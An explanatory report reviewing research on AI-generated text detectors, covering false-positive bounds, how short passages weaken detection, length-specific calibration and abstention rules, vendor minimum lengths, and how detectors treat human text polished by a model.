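Detectors can miss more of other unedited machine text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash read 642 academic papers and write a new abstract for each. Pangram missed just under 3% of these abstracts and GPTZero missed about 15%. The abstracts are much shorter than Epoch AI's passages, and the prompt asked for natural prose, so either difference could explain the extra misses.

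Style imitation also evaded detection most often in scientific writing. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages that Gemini wrote in an author's style, compared with 4 of Claude's 33. Perhaps the conventions of scientific prose make a model's usual patterns less visible, although the test wasn't designed to find out why.

Some of the misses were "Mixed" verdicts, which Pangram and GPTZero return when they classify a document as part human and part machine. Epoch AI counted these as misses because a model had written every word. They made up 12 of Pangram's 30 misses and 6 of GPTZero's 32. If "Mixed" counted as a flag, the miss rates on imitations would fall to 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero.

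### Writing in the user's own voice

People often ask assistants to imitate their writing. Someone might paste in a few old newsletter issues and ask for another like them, which is essentially what Epoch AI did. Memory features can have a similar effect by storing a user's preferences about tone. If the user later gives the draft to a different assistant, a detector there has to recognise an imitation, so the miss rates of 10% to 18% are a better guide to its accuracy than the near-perfect results on plain prompts.

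Imitations of ordinary users may be easier to catch than imitations of these well-known authors, whose writing the models had probably seen during training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate 565 Reddit accounts, giving it only the username and the forum. When shown its own imitations without the names, the model named the intended account from at least one of two comments for 74 of the 166 accounts that it said it knew and had recognised from real comments, and for none of the 149 that met neither condition. A model could still imitate an unknown writer's style if the user supplied samples, which contain more information about it than a username.

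### What zero errors can support

Zero false positives in 495 passages doesn't mean that the false-positive rate is zero. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of human passages, and its errors are independent of one another, the probability of seeing no errors in n passages is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 495, a detector whose true rate is 1% would have a clean result only 0.7% of the time. One whose true rate is 0.1% would have a clean result 61% of the time, so the test can't distinguish it from a perfect detector. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur 5% of the time:

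p = 1 − 0.05^(1/495) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

The approximation 3/n gives the same answer. Pangram's and GPTZero's results are therefore good evidence against a false-positive rate of 1% on this kind of writing, but are compatible with 0.5%, or one wrong flag in 200 human passages.

The bound is weaker in practice because, as Epoch AI notes, passages by the same author are not fully independent. If a detector misclassifies one of a blogger's posts as machine text, it is more likely to misclassify the next one too. In the extreme case, it would flag either all five of an author's passages or none, so the test would amount to 99 independent trials instead of 495, and the upper bound would be 3%.

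Larger samples can support a much lower upper bound on a detector's false positive rate. Desai and colleagues ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English documents written by people, and it flagged none. The upper bound is therefore about 0.03% if errors are independent. The researchers excluded texts whose origin they doubted, such as old web snippets with machine-written summaries attached, so the figure applies to English documents whose origin was not in doubt. One of the researchers works for Pangram, which also gave the project free credits.

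The same study shows that a developer may not need a specialised detector. Desai and colleagues asked general-purpose models who had written each document, without giving them examples or tools. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents and caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones, the same share as Pangram. The documents averaged 751 words. At list prices, GPT-6.1 Sol, another general-purpose model, cost $27 per thousand documents, and Pangram cost $376.

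These results don't extend to every product sold as a detector. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a test on ten Guild articles from 2020 to 2022. Pangram and Grammarly identified all ten as human-written, while Sidekicker called every one mostly AI-generated. Ten articles are too few to show that a detector is safe, since getting all ten right is compatible with a false-positive rate of 26%, but they are enough to rule out a detector that gets all ten wrong. A freely available RoBERTa detector in *Style as a Confound* (2026) also flagged more than 90% of human-written academic texts. Pangram has more evidence behind it, including near-zero error rates in Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

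### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

Epoch AI's human passages come from established writers, and many were presumably edited before publication. Applicants to a master's programme are closer to an assistant's ordinary users. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers 7,462 applications submitted to an American public policy programme between 2020 and 2025, each with at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. The researchers ran GPTZero and Pangram on all the essays and used those from the first three years to check for false positives.

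GPTZero labels an essay "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" with low, medium or high confidence. Pangram uses similar labels without a confidence level. The table shows how the false-positive rate depends on which results count as a flag.

| What counts as a flag | Essays, 2020 | Essays, 2021 | Essays, 2022 | Applicants with a flagged essay, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
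| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "Mixed", high confidence | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 11.9% |

With the strictest definitions, the detectors wrongly flagged at most three essays in a thousand. Counting "Mixed" verdicts multiplies Pangram's false positives by more than ten. A developer screening an assistant's inputs might well want to count them despite these errors, because the "Mixed" label is meant for drafts that the user has partly rewritten.

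Neither detector returned "Mixed" for any of Epoch AI's human passages. Even at 1.4%, the lowest rate for Pangram in the table, we would expect about seven "Mixed" verdicts among 495 passages, so the difference probably isn't due to chance. Epoch AI used a later version of Pangram (3.3.2 instead of 3.1) and passages by more practised writers, and either could explain the difference.

The last column also indicates whether errors cluster by author. If Pangram's 2022 errors had fallen on essays at random, about 13% of applicants with five essays would have had at least one flag, compared with 2.8% if the errors had all fallen on the same few people. The actual figure was 11.9%, so the errors were mostly scattered. If wrong outright "AI" verdicts are similarly scattered, the bound from Epoch AI's test is nearer to 0.6% than to 3%. Scattered errors also mean that a person who submits many texts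 is much more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once than the rate for a single text suggests.

Before scoring the essays, Isley and colleagues removed headers, copies of the essay question and formatting symbols left over from file conversion. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays (2.7% of the total), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. The count covers all six years, so some of the original AI flags may have been correct. Even so, stray material around a passage can evidently change a verdict, and people who paste text into an assistant often include headings, formatting or the question they are answering.

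The 2022 rates are the highest in every row of the table. Isley and colleagues assume that no applicant used a language model that year, because the application deadline was 1 December, one day after ChatGPT's release. But a few applicants may have used an earlier tool, or ChatGPT just before the deadline, so some of these "false positives" may have been correct detections.

### What older text leaves untested

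Running a detector on text from before ChatGPT shows how often it wrongly flags human writing from that period. Karr and colleagues ran Pangram and GPTZero on published abstracts from two periods. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. The researchers don't call these errors, because many of the later authors may have used a model. The additional flags could all be correct, or they could include some on unaided writing that now looks more like a model's.

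There is some evidence that people are starting to use more of the words language models favor. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson and Galpin, 2025) studied 22.1 million words of unscripted speech from science and technology podcasts. Words associated with language models became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no consistent change. Because the speech was unscripted, the speakers had presumably picked up the words themselves. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites a larger analysis, of about 740,000 hours of podcasts, that attributes a similar rise in words such as "delve" and "meticulous" to ChatGPT. A few more of these words probably won't change a detector's verdict on a 500-word passage, but neither study tested detectors.

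Old public text may also be too easy for a trained detector. Epoch AI took its passages from public sources of the same period as Pangram's 2024 training texts, so a detector could have trained on some of them. The admissions essays were private, so they are less likely to have this problem.

Desai and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models judge a text to be human because it mentions an old date. Claude Opus 5.5 gave this reason in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon were equally stable.

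False positives are hardest to measure on the messages people type to an assistant. Detectors can be tested on essays, blog posts and scientific papers written before ChatGPT, but there is no comparable archive of requests to a modern assistant. The public chat logs begin in 2023, when users could already paste in a model's answers. A developer would therefore have to collect new messages under supervision, for example by recording volunteers as they type.

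## Why are short passages so hard to judge?

The near-perfect results on blog posts and admissions essays come from passages of about 250 words or more. Many messages to an assistant are a tenth of that length, which gives a detector far less evidence. For comparison, someone who called a coin biased whenever at least 60% of tosses came up heads would be wrong about a fair coin only about 0.3% of the time after 200 tosses, but 38% of the time after ten.

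Detectors also tend to make mistakes on shorter texts. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human texts that a detector wrongly flagged as AI averaged 221 words, while those it correctly passed averaged 421. The most common length was 34 words among the wrongly flagged texts and 14 words among the machine texts it missed.

### How a threshold drifts

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out how a detector's false-positive rate changes as passages get shorter. They consider detectors that give each token a number and average the numbers over the passage, as log-likelihood does. If the numbers for human text have a standard deviation of σ₀, the average over n tokens has a standard deviation of

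σ₀ / √(ρn)

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, corrects for the fact that neighbouring tokens aren't independent. Because of the square root, the scores of passages a quarter as long are spread twice as widely.

Suppose a developer sets a threshold using human passages of n₀ tokens. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the average human score. Call that number z. If the developer then applies the same threshold to passages of n tokens, the scores are more spread out, so the threshold is only z√(n/n₀) standard deviations above the average. The new rate is

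FPR at length n = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than x standard deviations above its mean. The correction ρ cancels out because it applies equally at both lengths. For a threshold set at 200 tokens, the formula gives these rates:

| Passage length in tokens | Distance from human average to threshold, in standard deviations | False-positive rate |
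|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.33 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.64 | 5.0% |
| 50 | 1.16 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 30.1% |

At a quarter of the original length, the detector wrongly flags twelve times as many people as the developer intended. The formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length. For some detectors the average changes with length, and the false-positive rate can then fall as passages get shorter.

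Drift can also make a detector look better than it is when a test reports only the share of machine text caught. When Janga and Zhan simulated scores that fit their assumptions, a threshold set at 200 tokens caught 61% of machine passages at that length and 52.5% at 10 tokens. But at 10 tokens it also flagged 29.5% of human passages.

### How much text is enough

A developer can bring the false-positive rate back down by raising the threshold for short passages, at the cost of missing more machine text. Janga and Zhan give a formula for the shortest passage on which a detector can meet targets for both errors:

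n* = (1/ρ) × ((z₀σ₀ + z₁σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀))²

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the token scores of human text, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same for machine text. The term z₀ depends on the false-positive rate the developer will accept, and z₁ depends on the share of machine text the detector has to catch.

In their example, human tokens average 0 and machine tokens 0.25, both standard deviations are 1, and ρ is 0.54. To catch 80% of machine passages with a false-positive rate of 1%, z₀ is 2.33 and z₁ is 0.84, so

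n* = (1/0.54) × ((2.33 + 0.84) / 0.25)² ≈ 298 tokens

In the simulation, the shortest length that reached 80% was 300 tokens, or about 220 words. With thresholds adjusted to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the detector caught 31% of machine passages at 100 tokens, 15% at 50 and 4% at 10.

A developer with many honest users may want a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which raises the minimum in this example to about 460 tokens. The gap between human and machine tokens, which depends on the detector, matters even more because the required length is inversely proportional to its square. At the example's original false-positive rate, a gap half as large would require nearly 1,200 tokens, and no choice of threshold would change that. If the gap were four times as large, 19 tokens would be enough.

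### Three zero-shot detectors on real text

Janga and Zhan then tested log-likelihood, log-rank and Binoculars on Wikipedia articles, news stories and Amazon reviews that predate today's chatbots. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote the machine passages, each on the topic of a human passage's first sentence. The researchers cut every passage to its first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens and aimed for a false-positive rate of 5%.

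The table shows results for Binoculars and log-likelihood. The false-positive rates use a single threshold, set for 200-token passages. The true-positive rates use a separate threshold for each length, chosen to keep false positives near 5%.

| Tokens | Binoculars: human text flagged, single threshold | Log-likelihood: human text flagged, single threshold | Binoculars: machine text caught, separate thresholds | Log-likelihood: machine text caught, separate thresholds |
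|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 24.0% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| 30 | 21.9% | 2.0% | 15.7% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

Binoculars behaves much as the formula predicts. Its average score for human text was the same at every length, but its scores varied more on shorter passages. At 10 tokens, the formula predicts a false-positive rate of 36%, and the measured rate was 29.4%.

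Log-likelihood goes the other way because its human average moves. It was −3.46 at 200 tokens and −5.48 at 10, presumably because a language model has little context at the start of a passage and finds almost every word surprising. The full version of the formula allows for this:

FPR at length n = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀) + √(ρn) × (μ₀(n₀) − μ₀(n)) / σ₀)

The added term is positive when short human passages have a lower average score than long ones, which puts the threshold further above their scores. But short machine passages also score lower, averaging −5.35 at 10 tokens. Almost nothing reaches the old threshold, so the detector wrongly flags few human passages but misses nearly all the machine text. Even with a threshold set for 10-token passages, log-likelihood caught only 3.7% of machine passages, fewer than random flagging at a 5% rate would catch. Binoculars probably avoids the shift because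 it divides by the expected surprise, which is also high when there is little context.

Part of the change between 100 and 200 tokens comes from the choice of texts. Few news stories were as long as 200 tokens, so the 200-token group consists almost entirely of Wikipedia articles and reviews, and Binoculars does much better on reviews than on the other two genres. On reviews and Wikipedia articles alone, its true-positive rate averages 26% at 50 tokens and 60% at 200, so most of the improvement with length remains when the genres are the same.

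Drift also varies between detectors. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), Binoculars stayed stable down to 50 words, while RADAR flagged 61% of human texts of that length as AI-written.

The minimum-length formula is only a rough guide for real detectors. Janga and Zhan estimate from the log-likelihood scores at 200 tokens that the detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine passages with a 5% false-positive rate. The same calculation from the scores at 10 tokens gives about 6,000, because the gap between human and machine averages is much smaller at that length. They tested nothing longer than 200 tokens, so neither figure has been checked.

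### A separate threshold for each length

To prevent drift, a developer can compare each passage only with human passages of similar length. Janga and Zhan do this with conformal calibration, a way of setting thresholds by rank that doesn't depend on the scores following a normal curve. For each length, the developer scores m passages that people are known to have written. When a new passage of that length arrives, the developer computes

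p = (1 + number of human passages scoring at least as high) / (m + 1)

and flags the passage if p is no greater than the intended false-positive rate.

Suppose a developer has 999 human messages of about 50 tokens, and seven of them score at least as high as a new message. Then p is 8/1,000, or 0.8%, and a detector with a 1% limit flags the new message. If a person wrote it and it is the same kind of writing as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top ten is 1%.

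That 1% is an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn, and with a small sample the actual rate can be far from it. In simulations with 100 human passages, the actual rate was usually between 0.02% and 3.7%. With 2,000 passages, it was usually between 0.6% and 1.4%. With fewer than 99 passages, p cannot be as low as 1%, so the detector can't flag anything. For a limit of 0.1%, the developer would need at least 999 passages at every length.

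The method worked on the real detectors. Janga and Zhan randomly split their texts into calibration and test sets 300 times, and the average false-positive rate was between 4.9% and 5.1% for every combination of detector and length. But the length bands have to be narrow. A single Binoculars threshold for all passages from 10 to 100 tokens flagged 10.6% of human passages at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.

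Setting separate thresholds for different lengths also helps trained detectors, which don't simply average token scores. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) describes a classifier for Kazakh that wrongly flagged 26.9% of 50-word human excerpts at its default threshold. The classifier had partly learned to treat brevity as a sign of machine writing. Retraining it on texts with more closely matched lengths cut the rate to 13.2%. Fitting the threshold to the input's length, without retraining, cut it to 1.5% while still catching 79.4% of machine excerpts. Doing both cut it to 1.3%, but the classifier then caught only 67.3% of machine excerpts.

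### Right on average, wrong for one kind of writing

A threshold can have the intended false-positive rate overall but a much higher or lower rate for some kinds of text. Janga and Zhan calibrated on their three genres together. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold wrongly flagged 4.9% of all human passages, but 13.2% of those from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news stories. Conformal calibration guarantees the rate only for passages drawn from the same mixture as the calibration set, so the guarantee doesn't cover a user who sends mostly encyclopedia-like prose.

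The error can be larger when the new text comes from a very different source. Visokay and colleagues set the thresholds for their study of web pages to give a 1% false-positive rate on standard collections of human text. A freely available Pangram model then flagged 4.5% of the English-only web pages they used as human controls and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. Some control pages may have contained machine text, which would make these rates too high, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two groups.

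People also switch languages in messages to assistants and mix prose with code, lists and quoted documents. A developer could calibrate separately for each kind of text, but would then need many more human-written messages. Six length bands and five kinds of text make thirty groups, and calibrating them all to a false-positive limit of 0.1% would require about 30,000 messages known to have been written by people without help.

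### When to give no verdict

Calibration controls false positives, but a short passage still contains little evidence. At 10 tokens, a calibrated Binoculars flags about 5% of human passages and 10.5% of machine passages, so it misses nine out of ten of the texts it is supposed to find. Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule for abstention:

1. For each length band, set the threshold using human passages.
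2. Measure the share of machine passages that the detector catches at that threshold, with a 95% confidence interval.
3. If even the upper end of the interval is below a chosen minimum, return "insufficient evidence at this length" for every passage in the band.
4. Otherwise, judge each passage against the threshold.

The abstention rule depends only on a passage's length. If the detector instead abstained whenever a score was close to the threshold, the remaining passages would no longer be a random sample of their length band, and the calibrated false-positive rate wouldn't apply to them.

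With a minimum true-positive rate of 80%, all three detectors abstained at every length. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, and only on 200-token passages. With a minimum of 30%, the other two detectors also judged 200-token passages, but nothing shorter. The median story request in WildChat was 114 words long, so a filter that judged only passages of at least 200 tokens (about 150 words) would abstain on more than half of these requests.

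### Commercial detectors on short text

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas got a much more favourable result with commercial detectors. They took 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every text, of similar length and on the same subject. Jabarian and Imas then ran Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an old RoBERTa detector on both the human and AI texts.

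According to Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?*, novel excerpts and résumés were roughly 1,000 words, articles and blog posts 200 to 500, and reviews 80 to 130. Jabarian and Imas looked separately at texts under 50 words, which they call "stubs". There were about 160 human stubs and about the same number from each model, mostly reviews and blog posts. Because the vendors' fees rise with word count, the reported fees imply that the average stub had about 33 words, or 44 tokens.

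The ranges below cover the four models. The figures for stubs combine the genres according to their size.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts: human text flagged | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Novel excerpts: machine text missed | 0% | 0–3.2% | 0–0.6% |
| Amazon reviews: human text flagged | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Amazon reviews: machine text missed | 0–0.5% | 0.5–5.0% | 0–1.6% |
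| Stubs: human text flagged | 1.2% | 2.4% | not measured |
| Stubs: machine text missed | 1.7% | 9.5% | not measured |

Originality.ai returned a length error for some of the stubs, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of that test. The RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged 29% to 49% of human-written stubs as AI, depending on genre.

Pangram's errors rose as texts got shorter but stayed low. It did worst on news stubs by Claude Opus 4, missing 22%, but the percentages imply that this was two of only nine stubs. The human sample was also small, at about 160 stubs, so a measured false-positive rate near 1% is compatible with a true rate of 3%.

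The thresholds also favoured the detectors. For each genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that gave the largest difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates on the same texts they were testing. Pangram's thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.002 for restaurant reviews, 0.008 for Amazon reviews and 1.0 for novels. A developer screening new messages wouldn't know the best threshold in advance, and the messages wouldn't be labelled by genre.

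With a fixed threshold of 0.5 across the whole collection, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human texts and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the machine texts, depending on the model. Most of these misses were probably short. Pangram's average score for machine-written novels was 1.00 higher than for human ones, the largest possible difference, but for restaurant reviews the difference was between 0.80 and 0.89. If most scores were close to 0 or 1, a threshold of 0.5 would have missed somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of the machine-written restaurant reviews. Pangram's scores, like log-likelihood's, therefore seem to shift toward "human" on short text, so a fixed threshold makes it miss more machine-written passages rather than wrongly flag human ones.

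Jabarian and Imas also ran the machine texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewords text to get it past detectors. GPTZero then missed 26% to 77% of them, depending on the genre and model. Pangram still caught every novel excerpt and résumé but missed 2.5% to 5% of the Amazon reviews.

### Policy caps

A threshold of 0.9 means different things for different detectors, so Jabarian and Imas propose comparing them under a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate an organisation will accept. The organisation adjusts each detector's threshold to meet that cap on a set of human texts, then compares how much machine text each one misses.

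| Highest accepted false-positive rate | Machine text missed by Pangram | By Originality.ai | By GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–14% | 0.2–2.9% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% |

GPTZero's 100% comes from the way it scores text. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of human texts at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so nearly all its scores must be at one end of the scale or the other. The only way to get below 0.7% was to raise the threshold so far that the detector flagged nothing. A developer who wants a very low false-positive rate needs a detector that is accurate and gives finer scores.

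A cap on the rate of wrong flags suits an assistant because the developer can choose it by deciding how many users they are willing to flag wrongly. But Jabarian and Imas applied theirs to the whole collection, in which novel excerpts made up half the texts and stubs only 8%. A cap of 0.5% allows ten wrong flags in 1,992 human texts. If all ten were stubs, the rate among stubs would be about 6%. A developer would need a separate cap for each length band, which amounts to the calibration that Janga and Zhan describe.

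### Do the two studies conflict?

Janga and Zhan's best detector caught 22% of machine-written passages at 50 tokens and wrongly flagged about 5% of human ones. Pangram caught about 98% of machine-written passages of nearly the same length, with fewer false flags, so length can't explain the difference.

Genre explains some of it. Many of the stubs were Amazon reviews, and Binoculars did better on those too, catching 41% at 50 tokens compared with 10.5% for Wikipedia, though the 41% is still far below Pangram's result.

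The way researchers produced the short texts may also matter. Janga and Zhan cut longer passages short, so many of their samples are only the opening of a text. The stubs are complete texts that models wrote to a short length, and some are easy to recognise. One of the human examples is an off-colour joke from a 2002 blog, full of slang. Claude Sonnet 4's counterpart politely refuses to write jokes that could hurt people with dwarfism and offers to help with other wordplay. Even in ordinary Amazon reviews, the models wrote more formally than people did. On a common readability scale, the human reviews averaged a US school grade of 7.4, and those by the four models averaged between 9.6 and 14.1. If a user asks a model for a casual sentence or two, the result may be harder to tell from the user's own writing.

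The studies also used different generators, with two small open models in one and four large commercial models in the other. Neither study used the other's detectors or generators, so we can't tell how much this difference contributes.

The choice of detector is probably the main reason. Pangram compared several detectors on the same 2,038 human and 2,046 machine texts and reports false-positive rates of 12.8% for Binoculars, 12.1% for Fast-DetectGPT and zero for its own product. This was a vendor's test and wasn't about short texts, but it agrees with other evidence that Pangram's detector separates human and machine writing much more clearly than zero-shot detectors do. Janga and Zhan's formula implies that a detector that separates the two four times as well needs only a sixteenth as much text. The formula doesn't strictly apply to trained classifiers, but they too need fewer words if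 they get more information from each one.

Training a detector isn't enough by itself, as RADAR and the old RoBERTa detector show. Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, tested both families on the same student essays, which they shortened in steps from about 300 words to 50, always cutting at the end of a sentence. All four of their detectors got worse as the essays got shorter. Ghostbuster, a trained detector that combines word probabilities from several simple models, declined the most, and had already declined considerably before the essays were down to 200 words. A RoBERTa classifier that they had trained on essays declined the least and was the best of the four on the shortest texts, but its performance there was still very limited.

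The test was harder than a simple comparison of human and machine writing because it counted essays that a model had polished or rewritten as acceptable student work. Even on full-length essays, the best detector, Fast-DetectGPT, caught only 55% of the unacceptable ones at a 5% false-positive rate. The low results at 50 words therefore reflect both the short length and the difficulty of separating rewritten essays from generated ones.

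The two main studies can both be right. Simple zero-shot scores are close to useless on a sentence or two, while at least one commercial classifier can judge many complete texts of 30 to 50 words. Jabarian and Imas don't report results for the shortest stubs separately, so we can infer little from their work about a ten-word message. At that length, people and models will often write exactly the same thing.

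### What vendors accept

Vendors set minimum lengths that are more cautious than Jabarian and Imas's results might suggest. Masrour's *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?* (May 2025) gave the company's minimum as 50 words. His example was "delve", which was nearly 15 times as common in Pangram's AI texts as in its human ones. Pangram correctly judged a paragraph he wrote using the word and another by ChatGPT, but he doubted that anyone could tell who had written "a chance to delve into the" and who "opportunity to delve into this" from those phrases alone. Pangram evidently still scored Jabarian and Imas's stubs, which were shorter than its minimum.

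By January 2026 the minimum had risen to 75 words, according to Emi and colleagues.

| Product | Minimum length |
|---|---|
| Pangram 3.1 | 75 words |
| Originality.ai, website | 100 words |
| Originality.ai, automated access for developers | None, with lower accuracy below 100 words |
| Grammarly, automated access for developers | 30 words |

The Originality.ai figures come from the company's *Minimum Word Counts For Scans*, updated in May 2026, and the Grammarly figure comes from Grammarly's *AI Detection API (Beta)*. Quetext's *Why do AI detectors struggle with short texts?* is stricter, saying that 50 words are too few for a reliable conclusion and that the usual recommendation is 250 to 300. Companies set these minimums for business as well as technical reasons, so a low minimum is not evidence that a product is accurate at that length.

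Pangram's 75-word minimum is about 100 tokens. The average user message in LMSYS-Chat-1M has 70 tokens, and a quarter of the story requests in WildChat have 53 words or fewer, so Pangram couldn't be used on a large share of what people type. A pasted answer would usually be long enough, but a single memory entry almost never would be.

Even a long message can be hard to judge if it isn't continuous prose. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) recommends its detector for long-form writing in complete sentences. It warns that lists, instructions and templated text are more likely to cause false positives, and advises removing human-written instructions before a check. Messages to an assistant often contain such material. The detector also missed 1.5% of a sample from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, but none of 48,443 machine-written academic texts.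 The Chatbot Arena sample is probably closer to what people paste into an assistant.

For very short posts and direct messages, Pangram's *AI detection for trust & safety* suggests scanning several at once for a better signal. This can work for a social media account that posts only machine text, since ten posts of 30 words give the detector 300 words to judge. It is less suited to an assistant, where a user may type nine messages and paste the tenth. In Janga and Zhan's example, if a model wrote only half of the combined text, the average score would be half as far from that of human text, and the detector would need four times as many tokens. If a model wrote a tenth of the text, the detector would need a hundred times as many, or about 30,000.

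The same applies within one message. A pasted paragraph of 60 words is below Pangram's minimum, but 20 words of instructions bring the total above it. The detector will then return a verdict on all 80 words, a quarter of which the user typed.

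## What happens when human and machine wording are mixed?

In a message with 20 typed words and 60 pasted ones, each word has one author. Authorship is harder to describe in an email that a user wrote and a model then polished, because both of them shaped nearly every sentence.

### What should the label say?

Mixed text can arise in three ways. A model can polish a person's text, a person can revise a model's text, or a passage can combine sentences written by each. A model's imitation of a user's style isn't mixed text, because the model wrote every word. Neither is a person's manuscript that only a human editor has corrected.

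*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) calls text "heterogeneous" when human and machine passages appear side by side. Either a person or a model wrote each word, so a detector could in principle label every word correctly. The paper calls text that a model has polished "homogeneous". Even if the model replaces every word of a person's paragraph with a synonym, the ideas in each sentence are still the person's, so labelling individual words as human or machine makes little sense.

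The right label also depends on what "machine-written" means, which researchers define differently. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) compares several definitions. Crothers and colleagues include any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which would cover a letter in which a model moved one comma. Wu and colleagues refer to "content generated by LLMs", which seems to exclude that letter. Geng and Poibeau suspect that the actual target of detectors is narrower, limited to the kind of text that models write in response to common, direct prompts.

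If a user writes a letter and a model polishes it, the best label for a developer looking for carried-over text is "human, edited by a model", and a filter should probably let the letter through. A model's plan that a user trimmed and reworded is still carried-over model text. A typed question followed by a pasted answer needs two labels, one for each part.

### A person's text polished by a model

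In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested how detectors respond to this kind of editing. They took 300 human texts, 50 each from blogs, emails, news articles, game reviews, paper abstracts and talks, and had five models polish each one in eleven ways. Four requests named a degree of polish, from "extremely minor" to "major", and seven named a share of the words to change, from 1% to 75%. The researchers discarded versions whose meaning had shifted too far, then ran twelve detectors on the remaining polished texts, about 14,400 in all.

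Each detector used the threshold that gave it the highest accuracy on the 300 human-written originals and 300 fully machine-written texts. At its threshold, GLTR, a 2019 tool that sorts words by their probability under a language model, flagged 6.8% of the originals. It flagged 40.9% of them after GPT-4o had given them an "extremely minor" polish.

The next table compares GLTR with three commercial detectors on texts polished by Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and false-positive rate that Saha and Feizi report for each detector.

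| Detector | Untouched human text flagged | "Extremely minor" polish flagged | Fully machine-written text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 6.8% | 52.3% | 76% |
| ZeroGPT | 3.7% | 32.3% | 65% |
| Pangram | 0% | 42.6% | 75% |
| GPTZero | 7.5% | 64.7% | 80% |

These detectors flagged lightly polished text between half and four-fifths as often as text written entirely by a model. But the figures for the commercial detectors probably overstate the problem. Llama-2-7B seems to have followed the instruction poorly, since only 196 of its 300 "extremely minor" versions passed the check on meaning, compared with 297 of GPT-4o's. The thresholds for a flag were also very low, at 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero on a scale from 0 to 1.

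GLTR flagged 26.9% of texts when GPT-4o was asked to change only 1% of the words, and the actual edits were nearly that small, averaging 2% of the text. In one published example, a blog post, GPT-4o's "extremely minor" polish capitalised "wednesday", corrected "better then i expected", added commas and put asterisks around two film titles. Language models assign misspellings very low probability, so correcting a few can make a whole passage look more predictable. This probably explains part of GLTR's sensitivity, though it wouldn't apply to news articles that an editor had already checked.

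Detectors differed in how they reacted to polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 6% of the originals, 10.1% of texts after a request to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% after a request to change 75%. It therefore let most polished text through, which suits a developer who accepts polishing. A RoBERTa detector flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polish and 52.0% of those with major polish, so its results barely indicated how much the model had changed. Results also varied by genre. On average, the detectors falsely flagged 33% to 56% of talks after an "extremely minor" polish, depending on the polishing model, compared with 16% to 31% of paper abstracts.

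Saha and Feizi count all of these flags as false positives. The flags would be correct under Crothers and colleagues' definition, because a machine had modified the text.

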